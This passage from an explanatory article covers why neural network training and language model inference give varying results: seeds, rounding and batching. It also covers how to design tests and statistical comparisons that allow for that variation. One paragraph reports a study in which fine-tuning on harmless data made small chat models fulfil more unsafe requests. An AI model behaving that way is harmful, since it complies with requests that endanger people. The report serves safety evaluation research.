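To find out why the sources of randomness have such similar effects, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce the same variation. They trained the image network with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing a single weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest step the number format allows. Such a step might change −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

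The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). Both networks finished close to 90%, but they were different models. Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times, changing one bit of a different randomly chosen weight each time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images, which is nearly the same effect as replacing all the weights.

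Small differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A tiny difference in the weights slightly changes the next gradient, which changes the weights a little more, and so on through thousands of steps. By the end, the size of the original difference hardly matters. Any source of randomness that alters the weights at all therefore produces at least as much variation as a tiny difference does, and adding a second source changes little.

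This instability is a property of networks with hidden layers. For a linear model, the kind with one weight per word and category, the usual loss has a single lowest point, and properly tuned training reaches it from any starting point. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes to a linear model changed none of its test predictions, but adding one hidden layer brought the variation back. A retailer that needs predictable retraining has a reason to try a linear classifier first.

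*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) examines when a training run is most sensitive to small changes. The researchers copied a network at different points in training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both with identical random choices. At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. After only 0.5% of training, small changes had much less effect.

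Summers and Dinneen had found that the start of training was not especially sensitive to randomness. When they kept the first 50 of 500 epochs identical and then let the runs vary, the final accuracies were nearly as spread out as when the runs varied from the start. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made one small change and then removed all further randomness, while Summers and Dinneen let it continue for the remaining 450 epochs. Randomness also continues in ordinary training, so making only the beginning identical would not help the retailer much.

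### How far apart can identical runs be?

Pham and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 16 identical training runs, for six image networks and several versions of the underlying libraries. The widest gap came from LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Its best run reached 99.0% and its worst 8.6%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Four of the 16 runs failed to learn much. Among the networks without such failures, the widest gap was 10.8 percentage points.

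They then fixed all the seeds and ran the experiment again. For the three small digit networks, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2 points. But for WRN-28-10, by far the largest network, the gap was 2.8 points with random seeds and 2.9 points (77.3% to 80.2%) with fixed ones. The one-bit experiment makes this less surprising, since the libraries' rounding differences are at least as large as one bit.

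Accuracy on single categories varied even more. In the same 16 runs of WRN-28-10 with fixed seeds, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 21 camels, so one model got 8 right and another got 19, but that is still a large difference for models trained with the same code, data and seed.

In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of 901 researchers and practitioners either did not know that training runs with fixed seeds can differ or were unsure about it. The team also checked 225 recent conference papers that trained deep learning systems and found that only 19.5% had used repeated runs. Comparing networks on a single run each can reverse a conclusion. Over 16 runs with fixed seeds, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% accuracy and the smaller ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But a researcher who trained each network once could have got the worst run of ResNet56 (90.4%)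 and the best of ResNet38 (91.4%), and reported that the smaller network was better.

### Are some seeds really better than others?

Jordan (2023) showed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that choosing a run because it scored 95.2% and another scored 94.6% is often pointless. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best runs passed 95%. He then divided the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and found that the best quarter of the runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

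The reason is that the errors were almost independent of one another. For one particular image, 36.2% of the networks gave the right answer, and for another, 60.7% did. If the two events were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Retraining is therefore rather like tossing a separate biased coin for each test image. If a proportion εᵢ of the networks misclassify image i, and the test set has n images, the variance of the error rate should be

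Var = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the 0.149 that Jordan measured. From the small difference, he estimated that the models' accuracy on the whole population of images from which the test set was drawn has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Nearly all the variation between runs was therefore luck on this particular set of 10,000 images.

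Jordan also derived a way to estimate the variance between runs without retraining, for classifiers with two categories. If the error rate is e and the test set has n examples, the variance is approximately e/(2n). For a spam filter that makes errors on 5% of 5,000 test messages, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. The estimate assumes that underlying accuracy hardly varies between runs and that the retrained models are well calibrated as a group. For example, of the messages that 30% of the models call spam, about 30% should really be spam.

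Jordan's result makes some of Pham and colleagues' figures less worrying. Their test sets had only 2,500 images, so a gap of 2.9 points is about 70 images, and much of it may be luck of this kind. This doesn't apply to the failed runs of LeNet5, because a network that performs no better than guessing will fail on any test set.

Jordan also found exceptions. The underlying accuracy of networks trained for only 4 epochs instead of 64 had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Some language models also varied after fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The standard deviation in underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so it makes sense to train the larger model several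 times and keep the best result.

Even when all seeds are equally good on average, the models they produce give different answers to some inputs. Jordan cites earlier findings that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as either is wrong. If that holds for the retailer's classifier, Monday's and Tuesday's versions would send roughly 100 of the 2,000 daily messages to different teams.

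### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that these disagreements can be concentrated in inputs that the usual test set does not contain. This makes them matter more than if they were spread evenly over all kinds of input. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The data and the loss do not determine which of these models the procedure returns, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the seed.

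Suppose nearly everyone who asked for a refund in the retailer's old messages used the word "refund" and wrote from the website's refunds page, which adds a standard line to the message. A classifier could rely on the word, the line or a mixture of both, and any of these classifiers would score 95% on the held-out messages. If the retailer redesigns its website and the line disappears, a classifier that relies on the line will fail, while one that relies on the word will still work. Their scores on the held-out messages would not show this difference in advance, because the word and the line almost always occur together there.

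To expose such differences, D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which measure a model on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. They trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the standard ImageNet test set and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images. Similarly, models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina were equally accurate on photographs from familiar cameras but varied more on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. In language models, the seed affected how strongly predictions depended on associations between gender and occupation.

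Jordan's measurements are consistent with this. He estimated the variation in underlying accuracy at 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of object. He could not explain why variation rises when test data differ from training data. Underspecification is a plausible reason, since nothing in the training data makes the procedure select a model that also works on sketches over one that does not.

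Better training data can reduce the problem. If the retailer adds refund requests that don't contain the standard line, a classifier that relies on the line will have a higher loss, so training will tend not to produce such a classifier. But somebody first has to realize that a classifier might rely on the line.

### Seeds in language models

Most developers who build on language models fine-tune a model that another organisation has already trained (or "pre-trained"), rather than training one from random weights. The starting weights are then mostly the same in every run, and Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. In some of their experiments with BERT and the larger model OLMo, however, fine-tuning was less stable when it started from a later stage of pre-training.

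In fine-tuning, seeds still determine the order of the data and the initial values of any added weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning a large model is expensive. Existing comparisons show anything from slight differences to complete failures. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with ten seeds on each of several datasets of persuasive writing. On one dataset, mean accuracy was 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. One run produced a classifier that correctly identified none of the positive examples.

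Safety measurements also vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small chat models on harmless question-and-answer data, then gave them 440 unsafe requests and scored harmfulness as the share each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. The models in this test seem to have chosen their words partly at random, so the training seed may not account for the whole gap. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding did not depend on the seed. But a developer who compared two safety measures using one run of each could easily mistake a chance gap of nine percentage points for a real improvement.

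Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how variation between random seeds can mislead a project. They had spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes for fine-tuning large language models to reason in Greek. Then they retrained one configuration, based on a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the seed. Runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

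Error margins for benchmark scores usually include only sampling error, the uncertainty from having asked these particular questions and not others. For the Greek benchmark this was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the variation from training at roughly twice that. If 3.4 is the usual 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 across the seeds. But with only three runs, they calculate that the true standard deviation across seeds could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

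The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. That model did much worse on logic questions, and 41% of its answers left out the final line that the scoring program checked for. Other properties hardly changed, and all three models reasoned in Greek at similar length. A behaviour that the training data teach strongly may be the same under every seed even when accuracy varies.

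Other language-model results vary less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested models from three seeds on grammatical constructions, under more than 3,000 combinations of construction and training set-up. Results were mostly similar across seeds, and the constructions on which they differed tended to be those with low accuracy. Larger models may also be more consistent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. During training, the models became more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and small ones did not converge again. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, so models may still differ on unusual inputs.

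### Testing a model and testing a training procedure

A test of a trained model therefore applies to that model, not to the procedure that produced it. Suppose the retailer checks that Monday's classifier never files a report of a burning battery under "everything else". The result is good evidence for deciding whether to put that classifier into service, but weak evidence about the one that the same code will produce next month. D'Amour and colleagues likewise note that a stress test describes a single trained model, not the learning algorithm behind it.

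In a regression test, an engineer might change how the code prepares text, retrain once, and see accuracy fall from 95.0% to 94.7%. The cause may be a silent bug or an unlucky run, and as with DeepCrime's mutants, the engineer can only tell which by retraining several times. An improvement is just as ambiguous, and a lucky run can hide a bug.

Even with a fixed seed, a harmless code change can change the trained model. If an engineer rewrites the loss calculation to add the same numbers in a different order, the rounding may differ in the last digit, and after thousands of steps the result is a different model. A test that requires exactly the old accuracy would reject this change. A fixed seed is still useful for debugging, because with deterministic libraries an engineer can replay a failed run exactly. But a fixed seed also hides how often runs fail. If one seed in four leads to a run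 that learns nothing, as happened with LeNet5, a team that always uses the same good seed will not find out until something else in the code changes.

Averaging the predictions of several models, known as ensembling, makes the results of retraining more predictable. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, combining five networks reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.26 to 0.12 points, and the share of images on which two retrained models disagreed from 10.7% to 4.1%. This requires five times as much training. Combining five snapshots from a single run takes less training and reduced the disagreement to 6.1%. Some disagreement remained even with 20 networks, so the retailer would still have to repeat the burning-battery test on every new version.

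## Why can a fixed model give different outputs for the same input?

Suppose the retailer stops retraining, keeps one file of weights, and adds a language model that drafts replies to customers. A tester sends this model the same message twice and gets two different replies. The software may be designed to pick some of the words at random. If it isn't, the likely cause is rounding in the arithmetic.

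### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

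*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools and acts on their results. For simplicity, each possible action in the example is a single token.

| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
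| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent would deny this request about once in 50 runs. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most programs instead take the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

As in training, fixing the seed repeats the random choices made in sampling, so the same probabilities give the same tokens. But a tester cannot always control the sampling settings. According to documentation for a DeepSeek reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting the temperature causes no error but has no effect.

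### Floating-point addition depends on order

Greedy decoding removes the random choice, but replies can still vary. Anthropic's documentation, which *GYROval* (2026) quotes, warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Two lines of Python show where the variation starts:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20    # gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)    # gives 0.1
```

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) therefore leaves the stored value unchanged, and subtracting 1e20 afterward gives 0 instead of 0.1.

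Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits, so the order of addition can change the result even with ordinary numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

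### From server load to a different text

A graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which also affects training. Many engineers blame this for the varying outputs of a trained language model, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) argues that it is not the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, and generating text typically involves no operation whose result depends on which processor core finishes first.

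The variation comes from other people using the server. A server processes several requests together, as a batch, because this uses the GPU more efficiently. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the GPU library divides up the additions according to that size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires adding four numbers on a GPU with two cores. If the request is alone, each core adds two of the numbers and the GPU combines the halves, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, the GPU can keep both cores busy without splitting any request, so one core adds all four of a request's numbers in sequence, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. Both methods are correct, but their results can differ in the last digit.

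The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but it can change when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Each word became part of the input for the next step, so the rest of the two texts could differ as well.

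Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four models 50 times per configuration on four types of GPU, with other questions in the same batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts in both cases. Softmax explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could therefore use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how susceptible a reply is to this variation.

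Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so most of the variety came from later near-ties between possible next tokens.

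Both birthplaces are correct, and many such differences are equally harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a team tracking only accuracy would have noticed almost no difference.

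### Batch invariance and its cost

Software is batch-invariant if the output for one request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting three kinds of operation so that they always add numbers in the same order. For example, ordinary code might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts, depending on how much of the GPU is idle. The rewritten code always uses parts of 256 terms, with the remaining 232 in a last part. With this code, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

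A fixed order is slower because no single order is fastest for every batch size. Generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one operation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant code could reduce the number of tokens larger models generate per second by up to 74%.

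Newer methods avoid much of this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast code but always give it a batch of the same size, adding dummy entries when there are too few requests. Xin and colleagues also keep most of the fast code, but fix in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. The slowdown is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2025, at least for a team that runs its own servers. A retailer that pays for access to somebody else's model usually cannot turn on such a mode.

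Batch-invariant code also needs testing. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that generated a reply in two ways that should give identical text. The test passed on some types of GPU but failed intermittently on another, even with temperature zero and batch-invariant mode on.

### Numerical precision, hardware and serving software

Batch invariance applies only to one installation, because moving the model to different hardware can change the order of additions again. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems in BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across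 the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither accuracy nor answer length varied.

Nine points on the 30 competition problems is fewer than three problems, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about one point. A model of the same size that does not write out long reasoning varied by 1.7 points on the competition problems. Long answers contain more near-ties between possible next tokens, and a different token early on affects everything after it.

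FP32 greatly reduces the problem but does not remove rounding, and small differences remained on other benchmarks. Storing weights in FP32 also takes twice as much memory as storing them in 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing them in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 for each calculation.

The choice of serving program can matter even more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five serving programs with the same weights, hardware and decoding settings, and found that benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points. Test results from one program may therefore not hold when a team deploys the model to customers in another.

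### Classifiers

A text classifier like the retailer's can also give different outputs for the same message, even though it generates no text in which one changed token could alter the rest. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under different conditions. In FP32, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In BF16, the same change moved probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mostly where the top two categories were close. If the retailer sends a message to a human whenever the classifier is less than 80% sure, a change in probability can also affect where the message goes, even when the label stays the same.

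The largest effect came from padding rather than rounding. Software usually pads short messages with blank tokens so that every message in a batch has the same length. Some of the classifiers had padding on the left and numbered each token by its position in the padded message. A 10-token message then occupied positions 6 to 15 when padded to 16 tokens, but positions 22 to 31 when padded to 32. The model had learned to treat these positions differently, so it was in effect receiving a different input. For these classifiers, changing the padding changed the label in about one in five comparisons.

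This is better described as a defect than as noise. Numbering only the real tokens, not the padding, in both training and serving removed the effect. An engineer can check for the defect by running the classifier in FP32 on the same message with two different amounts of padding and comparing the probabilities.

Kasa and colleagues also moved trained classifiers from a GPU using FP32 to an ordinary processor using 8-bit whole numbers, as a company might do to save money. Classifiers based on BERT changed about 0.3% of their labels, which would be six of the retailer's 2,000 daily messages. Classifiers that instead estimate how probable the text would be under each category changed 5.6% of their labels on average, or 112 messages.

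When a change affects only the arithmetic, the label cannot change if the gap between the top two probabilities is more than twice the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities). For example, if billing has 50% and refunds 45%, at least 2.5 percentage points of probability would have to move for refunds to catch up. Kasa and colleagues used small gaps to choose which predictions to recompute under fixed conditions. In one experiment, recomputing 22% of the predictions caught all 44 changed labels.

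### Deterministic serving as a testing aid

Suppose an engineer changes how the retailer's software assembles its prompts, and the reply to a test message changes. On an ordinary server, the cause could be the edit or heavier traffic. With deterministic serving and the same installation, it must be the edit. Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy or seeded runs for isolating the effect of such edits and for replaying a failure after an incident. The alternative is to loosen the test to allow small numerical differences, which Thinking Machines Lab calls defeatism. A test loose enough to allow all of them may also miss a real fault, such as a compiler error that drops the most likely token.

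Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that language models should not be run or evaluated deterministically by default, because a single reply shows little of the probability distribution a model defines over replies. They tested 17 models on four standard language tasks and on reworded or otherwise altered versions of the questions, then divided accuracy on the altered versions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common one.

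This comparison is not evidence against deterministic serving. Taking a vote among ten answers is a different procedure, and it takes about ten times as much compute. It can also be done deterministically, because SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request and can reproduce all ten samples. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept deterministic modes for debugging and regression tests.

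Judging a model by one greedy answer can miss errors that appear when its replies are sampled. Suppose a retailer's model runs at a temperature of 0.7 and promises a forbidden refund in 2% of its replies to a common kind of message. The greedy reply is probably correct, in which case a test at temperature zero would pass every time, while 1,000 such messages would produce about 20 bad promises. *ClosureBench* (2026) reports a real example of hidden instability. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed overall accuracy by less than a point for four models, but one model lost 16.3 points on a narrower measure of the reasoning the benchmark was designed to test.

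Greedy decoding can even make a benchmark score noisier. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, it will typically get full marks for that question under greedy decoding, and if the chance is 40%, it will typically get zero. *GYROval* reports a calculation by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance rises by this amount if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

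### Repeatable failures and nearby inputs

On a deterministic server, a model that mishandles "Where is my refund?" will do so every time, so an engineer can replay the failure while looking for the cause. If the model handles the message well, running the test 1,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once. Neither result shows how the model would handle a similar message, such as the same question without the question mark. Removing the question mark changes the tokens the model receives and therefore the scores at every later step, so the model may choose a different token where two had nearly equal scores.

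A deterministic server makes it easier to compare a model's answers to different wordings of a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested several models on 902 mathematics questions in 6,596 different wordings. In a repeat run on four models, with the same wordings, identical settings and greedy decoding, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. A tester who finds that one wording succeeds and another fails on an ordinary server has to allow for this noise. On a deterministic server, the difference must come from the wording, although the tester still has to think of the second wording and try it.

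## How can a test pass or fail when results vary?

Suppose the retailer adds an automatic test that trains a small classifier after every code change and requires an accuracy above 94.4%. Correct code averages 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, so the test passes about 99% of the time. It fails the other 1% of the time even though the code is correct, which makes it a flaky test.

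If the retailer has 200 independent tests like this, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, a good build (a version of the software with no new fault) passes all of them with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 95% of good builds to pass, each test would have to pass 99.97% of the time. Flaky tests are common in ordinary software too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) cites two researchers who wrote about their experience at Facebook and advised their colleagues to assume that all tests are flaky.

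### Flaky tests in machine learning projects

Dutta, Shi and colleagues searched 345 open-source projects for cases where developers had dealt with a flaky test (*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, 2020). They found 75 cases in 20 projects. In 45 cases, the cause was randomness in the algorithm, usually during training. Rounding and special values such as "not a number" caused five cases, and inconsistent seeds caused two. One typical test trained a program to balance a pole in a simple game and required an average score above 20. The program sometimes picked a random move while it learned, so the score occasionally fell short.

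Developers dealt with the problem in many ways, and four of the cases involved two fixes each.

| Fix | Number |
|---|---|
| Loosen the threshold | 15 |
| Correct the test | 13 |
| Fix the seed | 12 |
| Remove or disable the test | 10 |
| Rerun the test when it fails | 10 |
| Correct the code under test | 9 |
| Change the test's settings, such as training length | 8 |
| Other | 2 |

Rerunning failed tests takes little extra work and greatly reduces false alarms. If a test that passes 99% of the time is rerun once after each failure, it passes 99.99% of the time, and 98% of good builds pass all 200 tests. But rerunning also lets more bad builds pass. A bug that makes the test fail half the time would get through 75% of the time instead of 50%.

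Dutta and colleagues also built FLASH, a tool that looks for flaky tests. It runs each test at least 30 times with different seeds and records the value that the test compares with its threshold. Once the distribution of these values settles, FLASH estimates how often the value will cross the threshold. It found 11 new flaky tests in the projects, and developers confirmed 10 of them.

Randomness does not always make a test flaky in practice. When Jarma and colleagues automated their 17 textbook checks for statistical models, 14 of the checks could in theory pass on one run and fail on another with the same model. But over repeated runs, the vast majority of the resulting tests either passed every time or failed every time, because the results were far enough from the pass/fail threshold.

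### What a fixed seed hides

Most of the values that FLASH recorded were identical in every run, and Dutta and colleagues suspected that this was because the developers had fixed the seeds. The practice is common. *To Seed or Not to Seed?* (Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic, 2022) found 461 tests in 114 machine learning projects that fail without fixed seeds.

A fixed seed makes a test repeatable by limiting it to one of many possible runs. When the FLASH team removed the seeds from a geometry library, geomstats, one test began to fail. The test drew a random point from a space and checked that the library recognised the point as part of that space. With TensorFlow, which used 32-bit arithmetic by default, the rounding error could exceed the test's tolerance of one millionth. The developers' seed had always produced a point whose error was within the tolerance.

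A seeded test that requires an exact value can also fail after a harmless change to the order of the random numbers. Another project, PySyft, had a flaky test that checked whether the loss had fallen. Its developers nevertheless changed the test to require a loss of exactly 0.18085284531116486.

Some developers accept that drawback. Dutta and colleagues proposed a wider tolerance to the developers of PsyNeuLink, who had repeatedly had to update an expected value after such changes. They refused because they wanted to look at every failure and decide for themselves whether their code was at fault. This is reasonable for a team with few tests and time to investigate. A team can also use both methods, running tests with a fixed seed after every change and with many seeds overnight.

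### What a wide tolerance hides

The alternative is to let the result vary and choose a threshold that allows for it. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) automated this choice. In one example, a test compared random samples with the distribution they should follow and required the distance between the two to be below 0.1. It failed in 17 of 500 runs. The largest observed distance was about 0.15, but a longer series of runs would probably exceed that. FLEX therefore uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods. It fits a curve to the largest observed values and extends the curve beyond them. From 100 runs, it estimated that 99.9% of results would be below 0.2, and a million further runs were consistent with this estimate.

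FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests. It set a threshold from the fitted curve for 17 tests, took a threshold directly from the observed values for two, and proposed reruns for nine. Of the 19 fixes the researchers submitted, developers accepted nine and rejected six, and four were still pending.

Widening a tolerance automatically can hide a bug. A test in Microsoft's hummingbird library compared a model's predictions with those of a PyTorch version of the same model, and allowed a difference of 0.00001. FLEX needed a tolerance of about 3.27 to stop the test from failing. The developers took this as a sign that something was wrong, and found a bug. FLEX is designed on the assumption that the code is correct, so somebody has to check whether the variation it measures is plausible.

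Developers who dislike false alarms often set thresholds that are too loose from the start. The main example in Xia, Dutta and colleagues' *FASER* is a test of an algorithm that alters inputs to fool a model, which passes if the model keeps fewer than 50% of its original answers. Changing a minus sign to a plus in the code made the algorithm less effective, but the result stayed below 50%, so the test still passed. FASER plants many such faults and looks for the threshold that catches the most while correct code still passes at least 99% of the time. For this test, it proposed 29%. It found a tighter threshold for 23 of 87 tests, which raised the average chance of catching a planted fault by about 16 percentage points.

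Longer training also makes results more stable, but it slows the tests. In *TERA*, Dutta, Selvam and colleagues (2021) searched for settings that make a test as fast as possible while keeping its chance of passing above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 99%, they sped up 133 of 160 tests, and the optimised tests ran 2.23 times as fast on average. The faster tests still caught all 12 past build failures that the researchers checked. A retailer with 200 such tests would need a stricter minimum, because only 13% of good builds would pass all 200 if each test had a 99% chance of passing.

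When nobody has written tests, a tool can also generate them and set their tolerances from measured variation. Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, ran 585 data science notebooks several times each and generated checks whose tolerances allowed for the differences between runs. The checks always passed on the unchanged notebooks and caught about 72% of planted faults. But only 2,442 of the 21,542 checks concerned model performance. Most concerned properties of the data, such as the number of rows or the average of a column, which vary much less than model performance.

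### A test as a hypothesis test

Any threshold on a varying result is a compromise between false alarms and missed regressions. The retailer's threshold of 94.4% rejects correct code about 1% of the time. With a single training run, the test catches a bug that lowers average accuracy by one point, to 94.0%, about 95% of the time. It catches a bug that lowers accuracy by 0.2 points only about 5% of the time.

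Statisticians treat the pass-or-fail decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new version is as good as the old one. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and the power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. A common convention is 5% significance and 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a regression of that size.

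The number of trials needed follows from these choices. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of a single trial with the old and new versions. After n trials of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((v₁ + v₂)/n). Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, 5% of the time, so that is where the test raises the alarm. For a real difference d to cross this line 80% of the time, d must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

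n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent resolves 90% of requests, and the retailer wants to know whether a new prompt has lowered this to 87%. A trial that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the old version and 0.1131 for the new one. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.03², or about 1,770 independent trials per version. With 100 trials per version, the retailer would detect the fall only about one time in ten. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 200 trials per version.

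The same formula applies to training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, close to what Summers and Dinneen measured for their image network, then detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes 7.85 × (2 × 0.25²) / 0.2², or about 25 training runs per version. For a classifier that trains in ten minutes, 50 runs take a little over eight hours, so the retailer could run this test overnight. It could also reuse the old version's runs in later comparisons. The test is impractical for a model that takes a week to train.

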